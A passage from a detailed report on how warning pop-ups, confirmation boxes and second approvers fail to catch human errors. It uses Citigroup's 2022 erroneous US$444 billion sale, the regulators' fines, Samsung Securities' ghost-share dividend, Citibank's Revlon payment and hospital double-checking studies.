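| Highlight, then a forced wait | 15 | 14.8 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 59% |
| Swipe the mouse across the text | 17 | 37.0 seconds | 5.1 seconds | 58% |
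| Retype the text | 6 | 57.9 seconds | 15.9 seconds | 74% |

The three designs that delayed people worked far better than the two that did not. Part of their advantage could come from the slower pace, since people who retyped the text had seen only six windows when the instruction appeared and had less time to become habituated. To check this, the researchers stopped the habituation phase after 22 ordinary windows for another group, and only 13% of that group noticed the change. The check is incomplete because 22 is still more than six. People delayed by an annoying window may also have been more motivated to find a way past it.

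In a 2014 follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues addressed unequal repetition more directly by varying how often people saw the window before its text changed. When the window had no special design, more repetition cut the share who responded to the change to a third. Some of the other designs also became less effective with repetition. With the two designs that forced people to interact with the text, people noticed the change just as often after many repetitions as after few.

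Swiping seems to offer the best trade-off in the table, taking about four seconds longer than an ordinary window once people had learned it. Retyping took about 15 seconds longer, or one extra minute a day for a trader who gets four warnings. Retyping an order quantity would probably be faster, since it is shorter than the sentence these participants had to copy.

These results give some support to ESMA's advice on retyping. But eight people retyped the fake publisher's name, installed the software, and still could not pick out the name afterwards. A trader could likewise copy a wrong quantity from the warning window without thinking about it. Retyping should work better if the window hides the quantity and the trader has to take it from the client's message.

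Slowing people down can also put them off legitimate actions. In a further experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, a game requested access to either a harmless cookie or every file on the computer. When people had to retype the request, the share who granted access to all their files fell from 51% to 7%, but the share who allowed the cookie also fell, from 57% to 23%. With a ten-second wait, 19% granted the dangerous request and 24% the harmless one, so the delay reduced both kinds of approval but did little to help people tell the requests apart. Each group had only about 30 people. A broker's clients would not tolerate a control that made traders abandon more than half of their correct orders, though traders have a stronger reason to persist than someone trying out a game.

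An extra click achieved very little by comparison. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users overrode theirs more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide only once about a warning, so another click won't change their minds. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues got a similar result when they added a second pop-up asking people to look at the publisher's name. With the added pop-up, 46% of people installed the fake software without being able to name the publisher, compared with 51% with the ordinary window.

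Changing a warning's appearance takes users almost no time and requires no extra action. In the phone experiment, it raised the rate of correct responses by 21 percentage points after three weeks and more than halved the rate at which the odds of a correct response declined. The effect on attention in the scanner was smaller. People's eyes still visited fewer points each time a changing warning was repeated, though the decline was about a third slower than with a fixed one. The researchers also had to keep changing the phone warning, using 16 designs and a new selection of four every four days. Three weeks is too short to know what happens when people have seen all of the designs many times, and a trader may use the same system for years.

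Better wording can change what people do without improving what they understand. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make it clearer and more persuasive. In a field experiment, nearly 30% more users chose the safe option, but the researchers concluded that they had failed to make the warning understandable. That is acceptable for a browser, because a user who leaves a site unnecessarily loses little. A trader who cancels a genuine order may cost the client money, so a trading system's warnings have to help traders tell real errors from false alarms, not just make them more cautious.

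## The 711 warnings at Citigroup in May 2022

Citigroup's order management system was poor at separating real errors from false alarms. When one of the bank's London traders entered the US$444 billion sale on 2 May 2022, the software listed 711 warnings in a single window. All the warnings were valid because the whole basket was wrong, but the trader clicked past them. The FCA and the PRA both investigated, and their accounts trace the order almost minute by minute.

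### A hedge on a bank holiday

That morning a client asked Citigroup to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares around the world. The trade would leave the bank with about US$1.075 billion of exposure, so it would lose money if share prices fell. To reduce that risk, a trader planned to sell shares, starting with US$58 million of European shares.

It was a public holiday in the UK, and the desk was without one of its usual tools, a spreadsheet add-in for breaking an index down into its companies and working out how much of each to sell. At 08:54 the trader therefore entered the European part of the trade directly in the order management system, choosing a preloaded index of European companies outside the UK.

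The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for money value. Each unit was worth US$7,684.40, so a sale of US$58 million required about 7,550 units. The 58 million units came to about US$444 billion, split into 349 orders across 13 countries.

### The one field the trader checked

According to the FCA, the trader checked the size of the basket before sending it by looking at a field called "Value at Benchmark", which normally multiplies the number of units by the price of the index. By default it used the previous day's closing price, which came from an external data feed. The feed had no data that morning, so the software replaced the missing price with −1. Multiplying 58 million by −1 gives −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected, so they clicked "Execute".

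If the feed had been working, the field would have shown about US$444 billion. Several other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them. Leaving the field blank would have been much safer than filling it with an invented price, because the trader would then have looked at one of the other fields.

Linklaters comments that a minus sign is presumably easy to overlook, but the trader may have seen it, since a negative value could look natural on a sale. The quantity box next to the value field was a better clue. It also showed 58,000,000, and the two figures could match only if one unit of the index cost a dollar. On a correct order, the box would have shown about 7,550. But the trader had just typed 58 million and expected to see it, so seeing it twice was probably reassuring.

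In both regulators' accounts, this check came before the warnings, although Linklaters describes it as if it came after. The order matters because, when the warnings appeared, the trader had already looked for a size error and found apparent proof that there was none. A warning about size would then have looked like a false alarm, even to someone who took warnings seriously.

### What the window contained

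At 08:56 a window headed "Trade Limit Warning" opened with the list of 711 messages. Only the first 18 were visible, and the trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens to see the other 693.

The PRA counted 65 messages about hard limits, which leaves 646 about soft limits. The software put both kinds in the same list. The main limits that applied to the desk's baskets that day are below.

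| What the limit measured | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | US$50 million | US$2 billion |
| Number of shares in one order | Not stated | 200 million |
| One order as a share of average daily volume | 30% | None for orders sent to the algorithm |
| Value of the whole basket | US$100 million | None in London |

The two hard limits stopped 58 of the 349 orders. There were more hard-limit messages than stopped orders, presumably because some orders broke both limits. The US$2 billion limit on a single order was over thirty times the value of the entire basket the trader meant to sell, so it let a great deal through.

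The two hard limits missing from the last column were more serious. In 2022, Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit of US$4 billion on the value of a whole basket, but the London desk had none. The software also blocked orders above 95% of average daily volume, but only if they bypassed the algorithm. The FCA found that either limit would have stopped the whole basket if it had applied.

A hard limit of US$4 billion would not have blocked smaller errors, so catching them would still have depended on the warning window. If the trader had used the correct field and typed one zero too many, the basket would have been worth US$580 million, well below the New York limit. The US$100 million soft limit on the basket would then have been the natural way to catch the error.

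That soft limit should have produced the most useful message in the window on 2 May too, because the total was the one figure the trader definitely had in mind. The basket did trigger the limit, but the PRA says the message was at the bottom of the list, and instead of showing a total it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." "Wave notional" is Citigroup's term for the total value of a basket.

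The field that the trader checked and the warning that should have caught the error looked like independent checks, but both relied on the missing market data, so both failed. Other fields on the order screen did display the total.

### Two buttons

The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". "Cancel all" would have cancelled the whole basket. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings", which cancelled the 58 orders over a hard limit and let the other 291 continue.

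That outcome seems to make little sense for this trade. The trader was selling a small copy of an index to offset the bank's exposure to it, and a basket missing 58 of its 349 companies was no longer a good copy. Even if every soft warning had been false, the hard limits were a reason to stop and rebuild the basket. This was easy to miss because the window mixed the 65 hard-limit messages with the others and had a button that mentioned only soft warnings.

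### Whether scrolling would have helped

Both regulators criticize the window because traders could override the soft limits without scrolling through the list. The FCA's press release (2024) attributes the ease of the override to "poor design". The criticism is fair, but forcing the trader to scroll might not have helped much. Reading the list at three seconds a message would have taken over 35 minutes. Few traders with a billion-dollar exposure would wait that long to start hedging it, and most would probably scroll to the end without reading.

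The trader may not have needed the hidden messages to notice the error. The soft-limit messages were mainly about individual orders worth more than US$50 million or larger than 30% of average daily volume. The trader meant to sell US$58 million in total across 349 companies, or about US$166,000 each on average. A single message about a US$50 million order should have been enough to show that something was badly wrong. The regulators do not list the first 18 messages, but they describe most of the messages as being of this kind.

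In this respect the warnings were much better than the one on the J-Com order, which, according to Mizuho, would have appeared on a correct order too. The basket Citigroup's trader intended was worth little more than half of the basket limit, and its average order was worth about 1/300 of the soft limit on a single order. The intended basket should have triggered few size warnings, if any, although the missing data might still have produced the message about the basket's total.

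Hundreds of size warnings were therefore very strong evidence of an error, but the window displayed only 18 lines at a time, so a list of 711 messages would have looked much like a list of 20, apart perhaps from the scroll bar. A trader used to seeing the window could easily have missed the difference. A line at the top giving the number of messages and the value of the basket would have made it obvious without the trader having to scroll.

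### Forty seconds and a second window

After the override, the software opened a second window, headed "Final Trade Confirmation". A small table in it showed 291 remaining orders with a total value of about US$196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

The first orders reached the algorithmic trading system at 08:56:40. Even if the warning window opened at 08:56:00, the trader dealt with both windows within 40 seconds. Reading 711 messages in that time would have meant reading about 18 a second, so the trader cannot have read them all. This inference agrees with the FCA's statement that the trader clicked the override without scrolling down and reviewing all of the messages.

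The times do not show how long the trader looked at the 18 visible lines, and neither UK regulator gives the time of either click. In forty seconds, the trader could have read several of the lines or just clicked twice and done something else.

It is harder to explain why the trader missed the error in the second window than in the first. The second window needed no scrolling and showed the correct value of the orders about to go out, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell. The regulators' criticisms of the pop-up concern the warning list, not this window. Since the trader missed the error here too, the length of the list was probably not the whole problem.

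The trader had decided to go ahead a few seconds earlier, which would fit Akhawe and Felt's suggestion that people decide only once about a warning. The number's format may also have mattered, since a long row of digits is easy to misread, but the regulators do not describe how the window displayed it.

### From US$444 billion to US$1.4 billion

Automatic controls then removed most of the remaining orders. The figures below come from the FCA.

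| What happened | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | US$444 billion |
| Hard limits stopped orders in the order management system | 58 | US$248 billion |
| The trader sent the rest to the algorithmic system | 291 | US$196 billion |
| The algorithmic system refused orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | US$7 billion |
| The algorithmic system accepted the others | 284 | US$189 billion |
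| Controls suspended orders that had begun to trade | 242 | US$163 billion |
| Orders stayed free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | US$24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares before the cancellation | Parts of 283 | US$1.4 billion |

The last row does not follow from the one above it because nearly all the suspensions came after the orders had begun trading. By the time of the cancellation, Citigroup had sold some shares under 283 of the 284 accepted orders. The suspensions limited how much the suspended orders sold.

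One of the four controls that suspended orders halted trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had loosened the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020 and never revisited the change. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, worth US$2.4 billion. The FCA concluded that a 5% limit would have stopped more orders and that the bank would have sold less.

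The trader's choice of a VWAP algorithm helped more than any warning did, because the algorithm never offered the full US$189 billion to the market at once. It still sold US$1.4 billion in just under 14 minutes, an average of US$58 million, the entire intended amount, every 34 seconds.

As the orders went out, an index of European companies outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. According to Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*, the main Stockholm index fell by as much as 8% in five minutes, and the selling briefly reduced the value of European shares by €300 billion. Fortune (2022) reports that the Stockholm index recovered most of its losses during the day and closed 1.9% below its opening level.

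The regulators say only that the sales "coincided with" the fall, and other people's selling may have added to it. John Plassard, a director at Mirabaud & Cie, told Bloomberg that the problem was less the mistake than the algorithms and stops it triggered. A stop is an instruction to sell automatically once a price falls to a certain level. Citigroup lost US$48 million, or about 3.4% of the value of the shares it had sold.

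### Why nobody else stopped the order

Two teams at Citigroup could have noticed the order after the trader sent it. The Algorithmic Service Desk usually monitored orders from the bank's own traders. It was short of staff, with one post vacant for a year, and on 2 May it had nobody on duty because of planned leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the order went out, it handed monitoring over to the Electronic Execution desk, which mainly looked after orders from outside clients and did not normally monitor suspended orders from internal traders.

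Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46 the system sent 284 information alerts to the monitoring screen, one for each accepted order, because each order was worth more than US$25 million. The PRA notes that staff could see on the screen that all the alerts came from one desk and one trader. The covering desk did not escalate the alerts or report the large number of suspensions that followed.

As clients asked why the market had fallen, the desk's staff were busy phoning other Citigroup trading desks and reading newswires to find out. Fortune reports that Reuters blamed a miscalculated index of Swedish companies, while the Financial Times traced the fall to bungled trades in several Swedish shares. Citigroup's staff had 284 alerts on their own system that would have shown them the cause, but they learned that the bank was responsible from a senior manager, after the trader had cancelled the order.

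The regulators do not establish whether the staff saw the alerts and dismissed them or never looked at them. Either way, the alerts had a similar defect to the warning window, because the software split one mistake into hundreds of separate messages. A single alert that one trader had just sent US$189 billion of sales would have been much harder to overlook.

A separate risk team watched for signs of disorderly trading across all asset types. Its monitoring system filtered out 226 of the basket's 234 main suspension alerts. This hid most of the value involved, although filtering is an obvious remedy for alert fatigue. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

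The trader found the error first, by accident. At 09:07 they opened the bank's risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. They expected to see the US$1.075 billion exposure from that trade, but the screen showed a position of US$800 million in the opposite direction, mostly in European shares and growing quickly. The trader returned to the order management system, discovered what had happened, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts.

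This check worked in much the same way as the one that had failed earlier. Both times, the trader looked for a particular figure on the screen. In the earlier check, the value field showed the expected figure because a price was missing. At 09:07 the figure was wrong, and the trader noticed at once. The confirmation window also contained a wrong number, but the trader may no longer have been looking for the right one when it appeared.

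### Whether habit explains the override

The best evidence that traders on this desk had become used to the warning window is the November 2020 incident, when a trader closed the window despite a correct warning about price limits. The message was "Some Orders have Client Limit Price and will be sent as Limit orders downstream." Nobody had told the trading desk about the software update behind it, so the trader had no particular reason to think that a familiar message now meant something new. The bank suffered a minor loss.

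The PRA's wording does not make clear whether the pop-up traders frequently received was that one message or the whole window, which the software used for every breach of a hard or soft limit. If it was the window, traders had regularly seen it for unimportant reasons for at least 18 months before the large error.

The trader in 2020 blamed these frequent pop-ups partly on missing market data, and market data was also missing on 2 May 2022. The trader in 2022 had already found the spreadsheet tool unavailable. If the desk was used to seeing the pop-up when data failed, the trader might have assumed that the data had failed again. This is a guess, and neither regulator makes it.

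The regulators found that the pop-up window was badly designed, that it mixed hard and soft limits and all types of breach in one list, and that traders could quickly dismiss it, or "click through" it in the PRA's words, without reading it. Neither regulator found that the trader had become habituated to the warnings, or that repeated false alarms had caused the override.

Other explanations for the first click are at least as well supported as habit. The trader had just seen a false confirmation that the basket was the right size, had a large exposure to hedge, and was looking at a list of warnings too long to read. Even a careful person on their first day in the job might have overridden the warnings in that position. Habit is more useful for explaining the second click, because the trader could have read the confirmation window in a few seconds and its total contradicted what they believed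 about the order.

Testing this properly would require knowing how often the desk's traders saw each window and how quickly they dismissed it. The regulators give no such figures, and Citigroup's internal auditors found in 2020 that managers were not monitoring overrides of soft limits.

Citigroup's window provided the pause that the FCA expects of a good pop-up, since the orders could not go out until the trader clicked. It was much worse at helping the trader review the orders, because the key figure was missing and the message about it was hundreds of lines down. The FCA does not explain what a good window should contain, so firms have to work that out themselves.

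The FCA says that a hard limit on the value of the basket would have prevented the incident, but only that well-designed pop-ups reduce the risk of an error. This caution about pop-ups seems right, because the trader also accepted a short and accurate confirmation.

### The fines

The two UK regulators fined Citigroup's London trading company a total of about £61.6 million in May 2024. Each calculated its fine by taking a percentage of the revenue of the business involved and then adjusting the result.

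| Step | FCA | PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue used | £480.8 million, from May 2013 onwards | £242 million, for 2021 |
| Percentage for seriousness | 15% | 25% |
| Starting figure | £72.12 million | £60.5 million |
| After aggravating and mitigating factors | £39.666 million | £48.4 million |
| After a 30% discount for settling | £27.766 million | £33.88 million |

The FCA chose May 2013 because that was when the New York desk received its hard limit on basket value. It described the lack of such a limit in London as the core of the bank's breaches, so its fine was mainly for the missing control rather than the poorly designed warning window. The PRA fined the bank for a wider set of failures between April 2018 and May 2022, including earlier trading incidents and the bank's slow response to the PRA's repeated criticism. Neither regulator set a separate fine for the design of the warnings.

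The pop-up contributed to several of the breaches. The FCA's Principle 2 requires a firm to act with due skill, care and diligence. Citigroup breached it partly by failing to review and consider revising the pop-up, which let traders override many soft limits without reading them. Principle 3 requires adequate risk management systems, and the FCA found that the pop-up was poorly designed and did not work effectively as a risk management tool.

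The PRA made nearly the same complaint under four of its rules. Three are general requirements to act with due care, to have effective risk management systems, and to organize the business responsibly. The fourth concerns algorithmic trading and requires a firm's systems to have appropriate thresholds and limits. The PRA included the window under this rule, and so treated how a soft limit appears on the screen as part of whether the limit is adequate. A bank could not answer the complaint merely by showing that it had set a threshold and the software had issued a warning.

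Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, also fined the group's German arm €12,975,000 for lacking effective trading limits and controls against erroneous orders (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). BaFin's announcement does not mention the warning window or the date of any incident, but the news site Zawya connects the fine with the mistaken sales of May 2022. At Zawya's exchange rates, the three fines came to about US$92 million, nearly twice the bank's loss on the trades.

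A Citigroup spokesperson told Reuters (2024) that the matter "arose from an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes", much as the bank had said on the day. This is accurate but leaves out that the trader who made the error also identified and corrected it. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings that the bank's controls should have stopped the order first.

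## Why confirmation boxes and second approvers miss the error

A confirmation box appears whether or not an order breaks a limit, so it can catch errors that thresholds miss. But Citigroup's trader clicked "OK" on a short confirmation that correctly gave the value of an enormous sale. Many firms also have a second person approve unusual orders and payments. Both checks often fail because they lead people to confirm what they meant to do instead of what the software is about to do.

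### What "Are you sure?" asks

After a slip, the trader still has the intended order in mind. When asked "Are you sure you want to send this order?", the trader thinks of that order and says yes. The answer is correct for the intended order, but the error is in the order the trader typed.

In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman calls confirmation requests ill-timed because people who have just chosen an action are usually certain they want it. They think about the action, such as deleting or sending, and pay less attention to the details, such as which file or how many shares. He recommends displaying both the action and these details prominently.

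Norman thinks a confirmation can catch a slip if it comes as a surprise. In one example, he means to type a capital W but presses the shortcut that closes the window. A confirmation box appears, and he realizes what he has done. In another, he means to close a window of temporary notes, but a different window is active. He expects the box this time, so he accepts it without reading it and loses his work.

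A trader expects a confirmation box that appears after every click on "Execute", and the box looks much the same whether or not the order has an extra zero.

The wording of a confirmation box can make an error harder to notice. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent the public a false missile alert. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) reports that the US communications regulator criticized the alert software for using the same screens and confirmation language for drills and real alerts. An employee who meant to start a drill but selected a real alert would have seen the question they expected and confirmed it. The design made such a slip easy, although the 2018 alert may have had a different cause.

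### One order shown in three ways

A more useful confirmation shows the consequence of the order in a form that the operator did not type, such as its total value. Suppose, in an invented example, that a trader means to sell 12,000 shares at €45 each but types 120,000. The confirmation would show €5.4 million, about eleven times the desk's usual order of about €500,000.

| What the box shows | Correct order | Order with an extra zero |
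|---|---|---|
| The number typed | Sell 12,000 shares | Sell 120,000 shares |
| The money total | Sell €540,000 of shares | Sell €5,400,000 of shares |
| A multiple of the usual order | 1.1 times the usual size | 10.8 times the usual size |

Some confirmation boxes only repeat what the trader typed. To find an error, the trader has to compare the number with the client's instruction, and someone who has just typed the number may see the one they expect rather than the one on the screen.

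The money total is a better check because the software calculates it from the quantity and the price, and it is particularly useful if the client gave the instruction in money. But the trader still has to know roughly what the total should be and count the digits correctly. Citigroup's confirmation showed that a correct total is not always enough.

Given the multiple, the trader doesn't have to make the comparison. Most correct orders would have a multiple near 1, so 10.8 stands out even to someone who has forgotten the exact quantity. Norman proposes a similar check for bank transfers. He imagines sending US$1,000 to a Korean account and entering the equivalent in won, about 1,000,000, in the dollar field. Software that compared the amount with his normal transfers would flag it.

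The multiple does not expose every error. If the trader swaps two digits and types 21,000, the order is only 1.9 times the usual size, which would not stand out. Entering a purchase instead of a sale does not change the multiple, so the box would also need to show the desk's resulting position. The multiple is also of little use on a desk whose orders range from €50,000 to €50 million, because there is hardly a usual size to compare against. And a trader who sees "1.1 times" all day may stop reading that too, so it would be better to make the multiple prominent only when it is large.

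### The right number in the wrong unit

In April 2018, the South Korean broker Samsung Securities made an error that repeating the number could hardly have revealed, because only the unit was wrong. Employees who held shares through a company plan were due a dividend of 1,000 won per share. According to DW's *Samsung Securities raided over share blunder* (2018), an official entered 1,000 shares per share instead, and the firm issued 2.8 billion shares to its staff, more than 30 times as many as existed.

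The entry had the right numbers but the wrong unit, shares instead of won. Staff held about 2.8 million shares, so the correct dividend of 1,000 won per share came to 2.8 billion won, and the entry instead created 2.8 billion shares. A confirmation could have displayed either 1,000 or 2.8 billion and looked right to anyone who did not read the unit. A message that the entry would create 30 times as many shares as the company had issued would have been much harder to accept.

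The Financial Services Commission (FSC), which sets South Korea's financial policy, responded by making the error harder to enter. FSC's *Measures to Improve Stock Trading System* (2018) required brokers to handle cash and share dividends in two separate systems and to pay the cash through banks' electronic systems. An employee paying a cash dividend could not then enter shares instead. The FSC blamed flaws in internal and external controls for the failure to catch the error earlier, but it did not say in its announcement who approved the entry, so the case is better evidence about the design of the entry process than about second approval.

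### Catching errors as people type

Software can also catch some slips before a confirmation appears. Thimbleby and Cairns (2010), in *Reducing number entry errors*, studied the "out by 10" error, in which a misplaced decimal point or a wrong number of zeros makes a value ten times too large or too small. They found that very few systems try to detect or block errors in typed numbers, and some handle faulty entries arbitrarily. For example, software could silently turn "1.9.8" into 1.98 or 1.9, when the safe response is to refuse the entry.

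Under assumptions that Thimbleby and Cairns consider reasonable, a better interface would halve the probability of an out by 10 error. The later paper *Unreliable numbers* (Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns, 2015) used Monte Carlo methods, simulating large numbers of random cases to estimate how often different designs lead to errors, and concluded that many widely used designs cause unnecessary ones. Both results depend on how closely the modelled errors resemble real ones, and neither measures how much a trading firm would save.

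Better number entry cannot catch a valid number typed into the wrong field. The share count of 610,000, the price of 1 yen and Citigroup's 58 million were all properly formed numbers.

### Undo, and where it stops working

Some software designers would drop the confirmation and let people undo the action instead. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, Platt says he has never seen anyone thank a confirmation box and click "No". That is an anecdote, and people who catch a slip this way may forget about it. The designer Aza Raskin makes a more careful case in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart. He argues that with enough practice, closing a document and dismissing the box become a single gesture, so the person confirms before having a chance to think.

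Raskin also rejects confirmation boxes that require typing, because people concentrate on the typing and forget the decision. The experiment with the fake Microsoft prompt only partly supports him, since making people retype the publisher's name still roughly halved installations.

Undo can work even though attention failed at the moment of the slip, because the person can notice the error afterwards from its result. Norman considers undo perhaps the most powerful tool for limiting the damage from errors, but adds that it is not always possible and sometimes works only immediately after the action.

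Undo is harder when other people are involved. A reader commenting on Raskin's article asked how undo should work if someone deletes text in a shared document and somebody else then types in the same place. The problem is much worse in a market, because once an order trades, the shares belong to a buyer who may already have sold them on. The trader can cancel the part that has not traded, but reversing the rest takes the buyer's agreement or a decision by the exchange. Buying the shares back, as Mizuho did, is a new trade at a new price.

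Samsung Securities took almost an hour to withdraw most of the mistaken shares from its employees' accounts, and it could not withdraw those already sold to outsiders. The Korea Times (2019) reports that 16 employees sold 5.01 million shares, worth 182 billion won, despite repeated warnings that the shares were a mistake. That was less than 0.2% of the shares issued by mistake, yet at least one investor sued the firm over the resulting losses. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Securities Ordered to Compensate for "Ghost Stock" Dividend Error* reports that an appeal court upheld an order for the firm to pay this investor half of the amount lost, about 28 million won.

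The time between noticing an error and stopping it also matters. According to South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC), Samsung Securities took 37 minutes to halt trading in the shares after recognizing the mistake. The FSC therefore told brokers to install an emergency button that immediately stops their employees' erroneous trades.

Trading firms can imitate an undo function by delaying when an order becomes irreversible. For example, a system could hold each order for ten seconds and show the trader the resulting position beside a cancel button. But the button only helps once someone notices the error. Citigroup's execution algorithm accidentally provided a longer delay, and the trader still took more than ten minutes to notice anything wrong.

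### Three people approve the Revlon payment

A second person might notice the error sooner. Hawaii's alert software let a single employee both issue and confirm a real alert, and the regulator criticized it for this. Citibank, Citigroup's main banking subsidiary, required three people to approve a large payment in August 2020, but all three approved the wrong payment.

Citibank's error was in a payment, not a trade. The bank administered a US$1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. Midpage's *In re Citibank* (2022), a summary of the court case, says the bank meant to pay the lenders US$7.8 million in interest but sent about US$894 million, roughly 115 times as much.

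According to the 2021 opinion of the US District Court in Manhattan, one contractor entered the payment, another checked it, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. To make the interest payment, they had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank. Under the bank's manual, this required changing three fields, but all three people believed that changing one was enough. The manager approved the payment with a note that the principal was going to the internal account.

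The software then warned that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, but did not show the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so "yes" was the right answer for the intended payment. The warning would have been useful if it had shown that US$894 million was about to leave.

According to the court, the manager did think about where the principal was going, so confirmation fatigue does not explain this approval well. All three people made the same error, and it was a mistake rather than a slip. Norman points out that after a mistake, careful monitoring can increase people's confidence, because each step is consistent with the wrong plan.

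Citibank noticed the error the next day and recovered about US$385 million by asking for the money back. The District Court ruled that the other lenders could keep the money, which would have cost the bank about US$500 million, according to LexBlog. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 2022.

### How much a second check can add

The benefit of a second check depends on how often the second person misses the errors that the first person missed:

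errors missed by both = errors missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose the first person misses 100 out of 1,000 errors. If the second person works independently and also misses 10% of those 100, 10 errors get through. A second person who is just as competent but usually accepts what the first has done might miss 80% of them, letting 80 through.

A second check can let more errors through if the first person relaxes because somebody else will look. If the first person then misses 150 errors, 120 get through in the second case, which is more than the 100 that one careful person would have missed alone. These figures are invented, but the Revlon payment is close to the extreme case in which everyone misses the same error and extra approvers add nothing.

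### What hospitals found

Hospitals have studied second checks more than trading firms have, because many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The evidence that this reduces errors is weak. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double checking, one found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy.

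A large later study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban et al., 2021), helps explain why the benefit of double-checking is hard to find. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses.

| What the nurses did when the rules required a double check | Doses | Share |
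|---|---|---|
| Checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| Checked after one nurse had shared information with the other | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Did not check, or did not finish | 231 | 6.5% |

The middle row is what researchers call a primed check. If one nurse holds out a syringe and says "five milligrams, as prescribed", the nurse checking it is likely to look for five milligrams. An approver who opens a completed order and compares it with the trader's explanation is primed in much the same way.

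Required double checks were not significantly associated with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range, from 35% lower to 21% higher, is too wide to rule out a useful benefit. Westbrook and colleagues nevertheless conclude that primed checks had no benefit. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to establish whether independence would have helped.

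The results were better when double-checking was optional. Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses that did not require it, and the odds of an error on those doses were 29% lower. A nurse who asks for help may have a particular doubt, which gives the second nurse something definite to check. Nurses who ask may also be more careful in general, and the two explanations are hard to separate in an observational study.

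Other results are more favourable to double checking, though they have similar weaknesses. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of hospital records, found that double checking was associated with lower odds of harmful medication errors. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checking and 2.98 with single checking, or one error avoided for about every 1,160 medicines. Westbrook and colleagues found that a double check took 6.4 minutes on average, so avoiding one error would take about 124 hours of checking.

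This could still be worthwhile for a dangerous drug or a very large payment. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* accepts that good studies are scarce but argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. The arithmetic above also supports using them selectively.

A second signature is little evidence of what the second person checked. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, the item they completed most often. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, also describe nurses relying on each other to catch errors and junior nurses hesitating to question a senior colleague. A junior employee approving a senior trader's order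 could easily hesitate for the same reason.

### Making the second check independent

To check an order independently, the approver needs to see the client's instruction before seeing what the trader entered. The approver could then enter the company, the quantity and whether to buy or sell, and the software could compare the two entries. This would catch a slip, or a misreading unless both people misread the instruction in the same way.

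Having a second person enter the same payment would not necessarily have caught the Revlon error. That person would probably have changed the same single field, since all three people involved misunderstood the software in the same way. A better check would have been to ask them how much money should leave the bank. They knew they were making an interest payment, so the software could have compared their answer of US$7.8 million with the US$894 million it was about to send.

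A machine with its own source of information can also make the comparison. Norman describes nurses scanning the codes on a medicine and on the patient's wristband to check that they match, which does not depend on a colleague's opinion. He recommends defences that work in very different ways, so that they are less likely to share a weakness. A broker can similarly compare each order automatically with the client's electronic instruction, where one exists.

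Independent human checks are too slow to use on every order. If each took as long as a double check in the children's hospital, checking all 200 orders that the invented trader sends each day would take about 21 hours. Checking only the four that trigger warnings would take about 26 minutes, but even a six-minute delay is long for an urgent sale in a falling market.

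## How firms let overrides and limits go unreviewed

A firm can also review overrides after the orders have gone out, when no client is waiting. This review cannot stop an order, but it can show whether traders read the warnings and whether the limits that trigger them are well chosen. Several large banks and brokers neglected such reviews. In some cases nobody examined the overrides. In others, staff loosened limits and did not restore them, or messages went to people who had no instructions to act on them.

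Most of the evidence comes from settlements with regulators. The three US firms discussed here, Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Knight Capital, neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court has tested them.

### Overrides at Citigroup

According to the PRA, Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020, 21 months before the US$444 billion order, that managers of the bank's cash equities business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa did not monitor whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate. The finding covered limits on value, price and share of average daily volume in two trading systems, including the order management system that produced the 711 warnings in 2022. The auditors warned that erroneous orders could go through and disrupt the market. In October the bank's compliance reviewers reported the same gap.

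The bank's managers had their own process for assessing controls, but it had not picked up any of the problems in the August report.

The auditors' finding does not prove that nobody monitored overrides on the desk that made the 2022 error. That desk, Delta One, traded products that track share prices and was separate from cash equities. Two other internal reports in late 2020 criticized Delta One's controls, but the PRA's summaries of them do not mention overrides. The PRA says that by the end of May 2022 Citigroup had fixed most of the problems its reviewers had raised, but does not say whether this was one of them. Still, it would be surprising if the bank had carefully monitored overrides on Delta One while ignoring them on other desks that used the same software.

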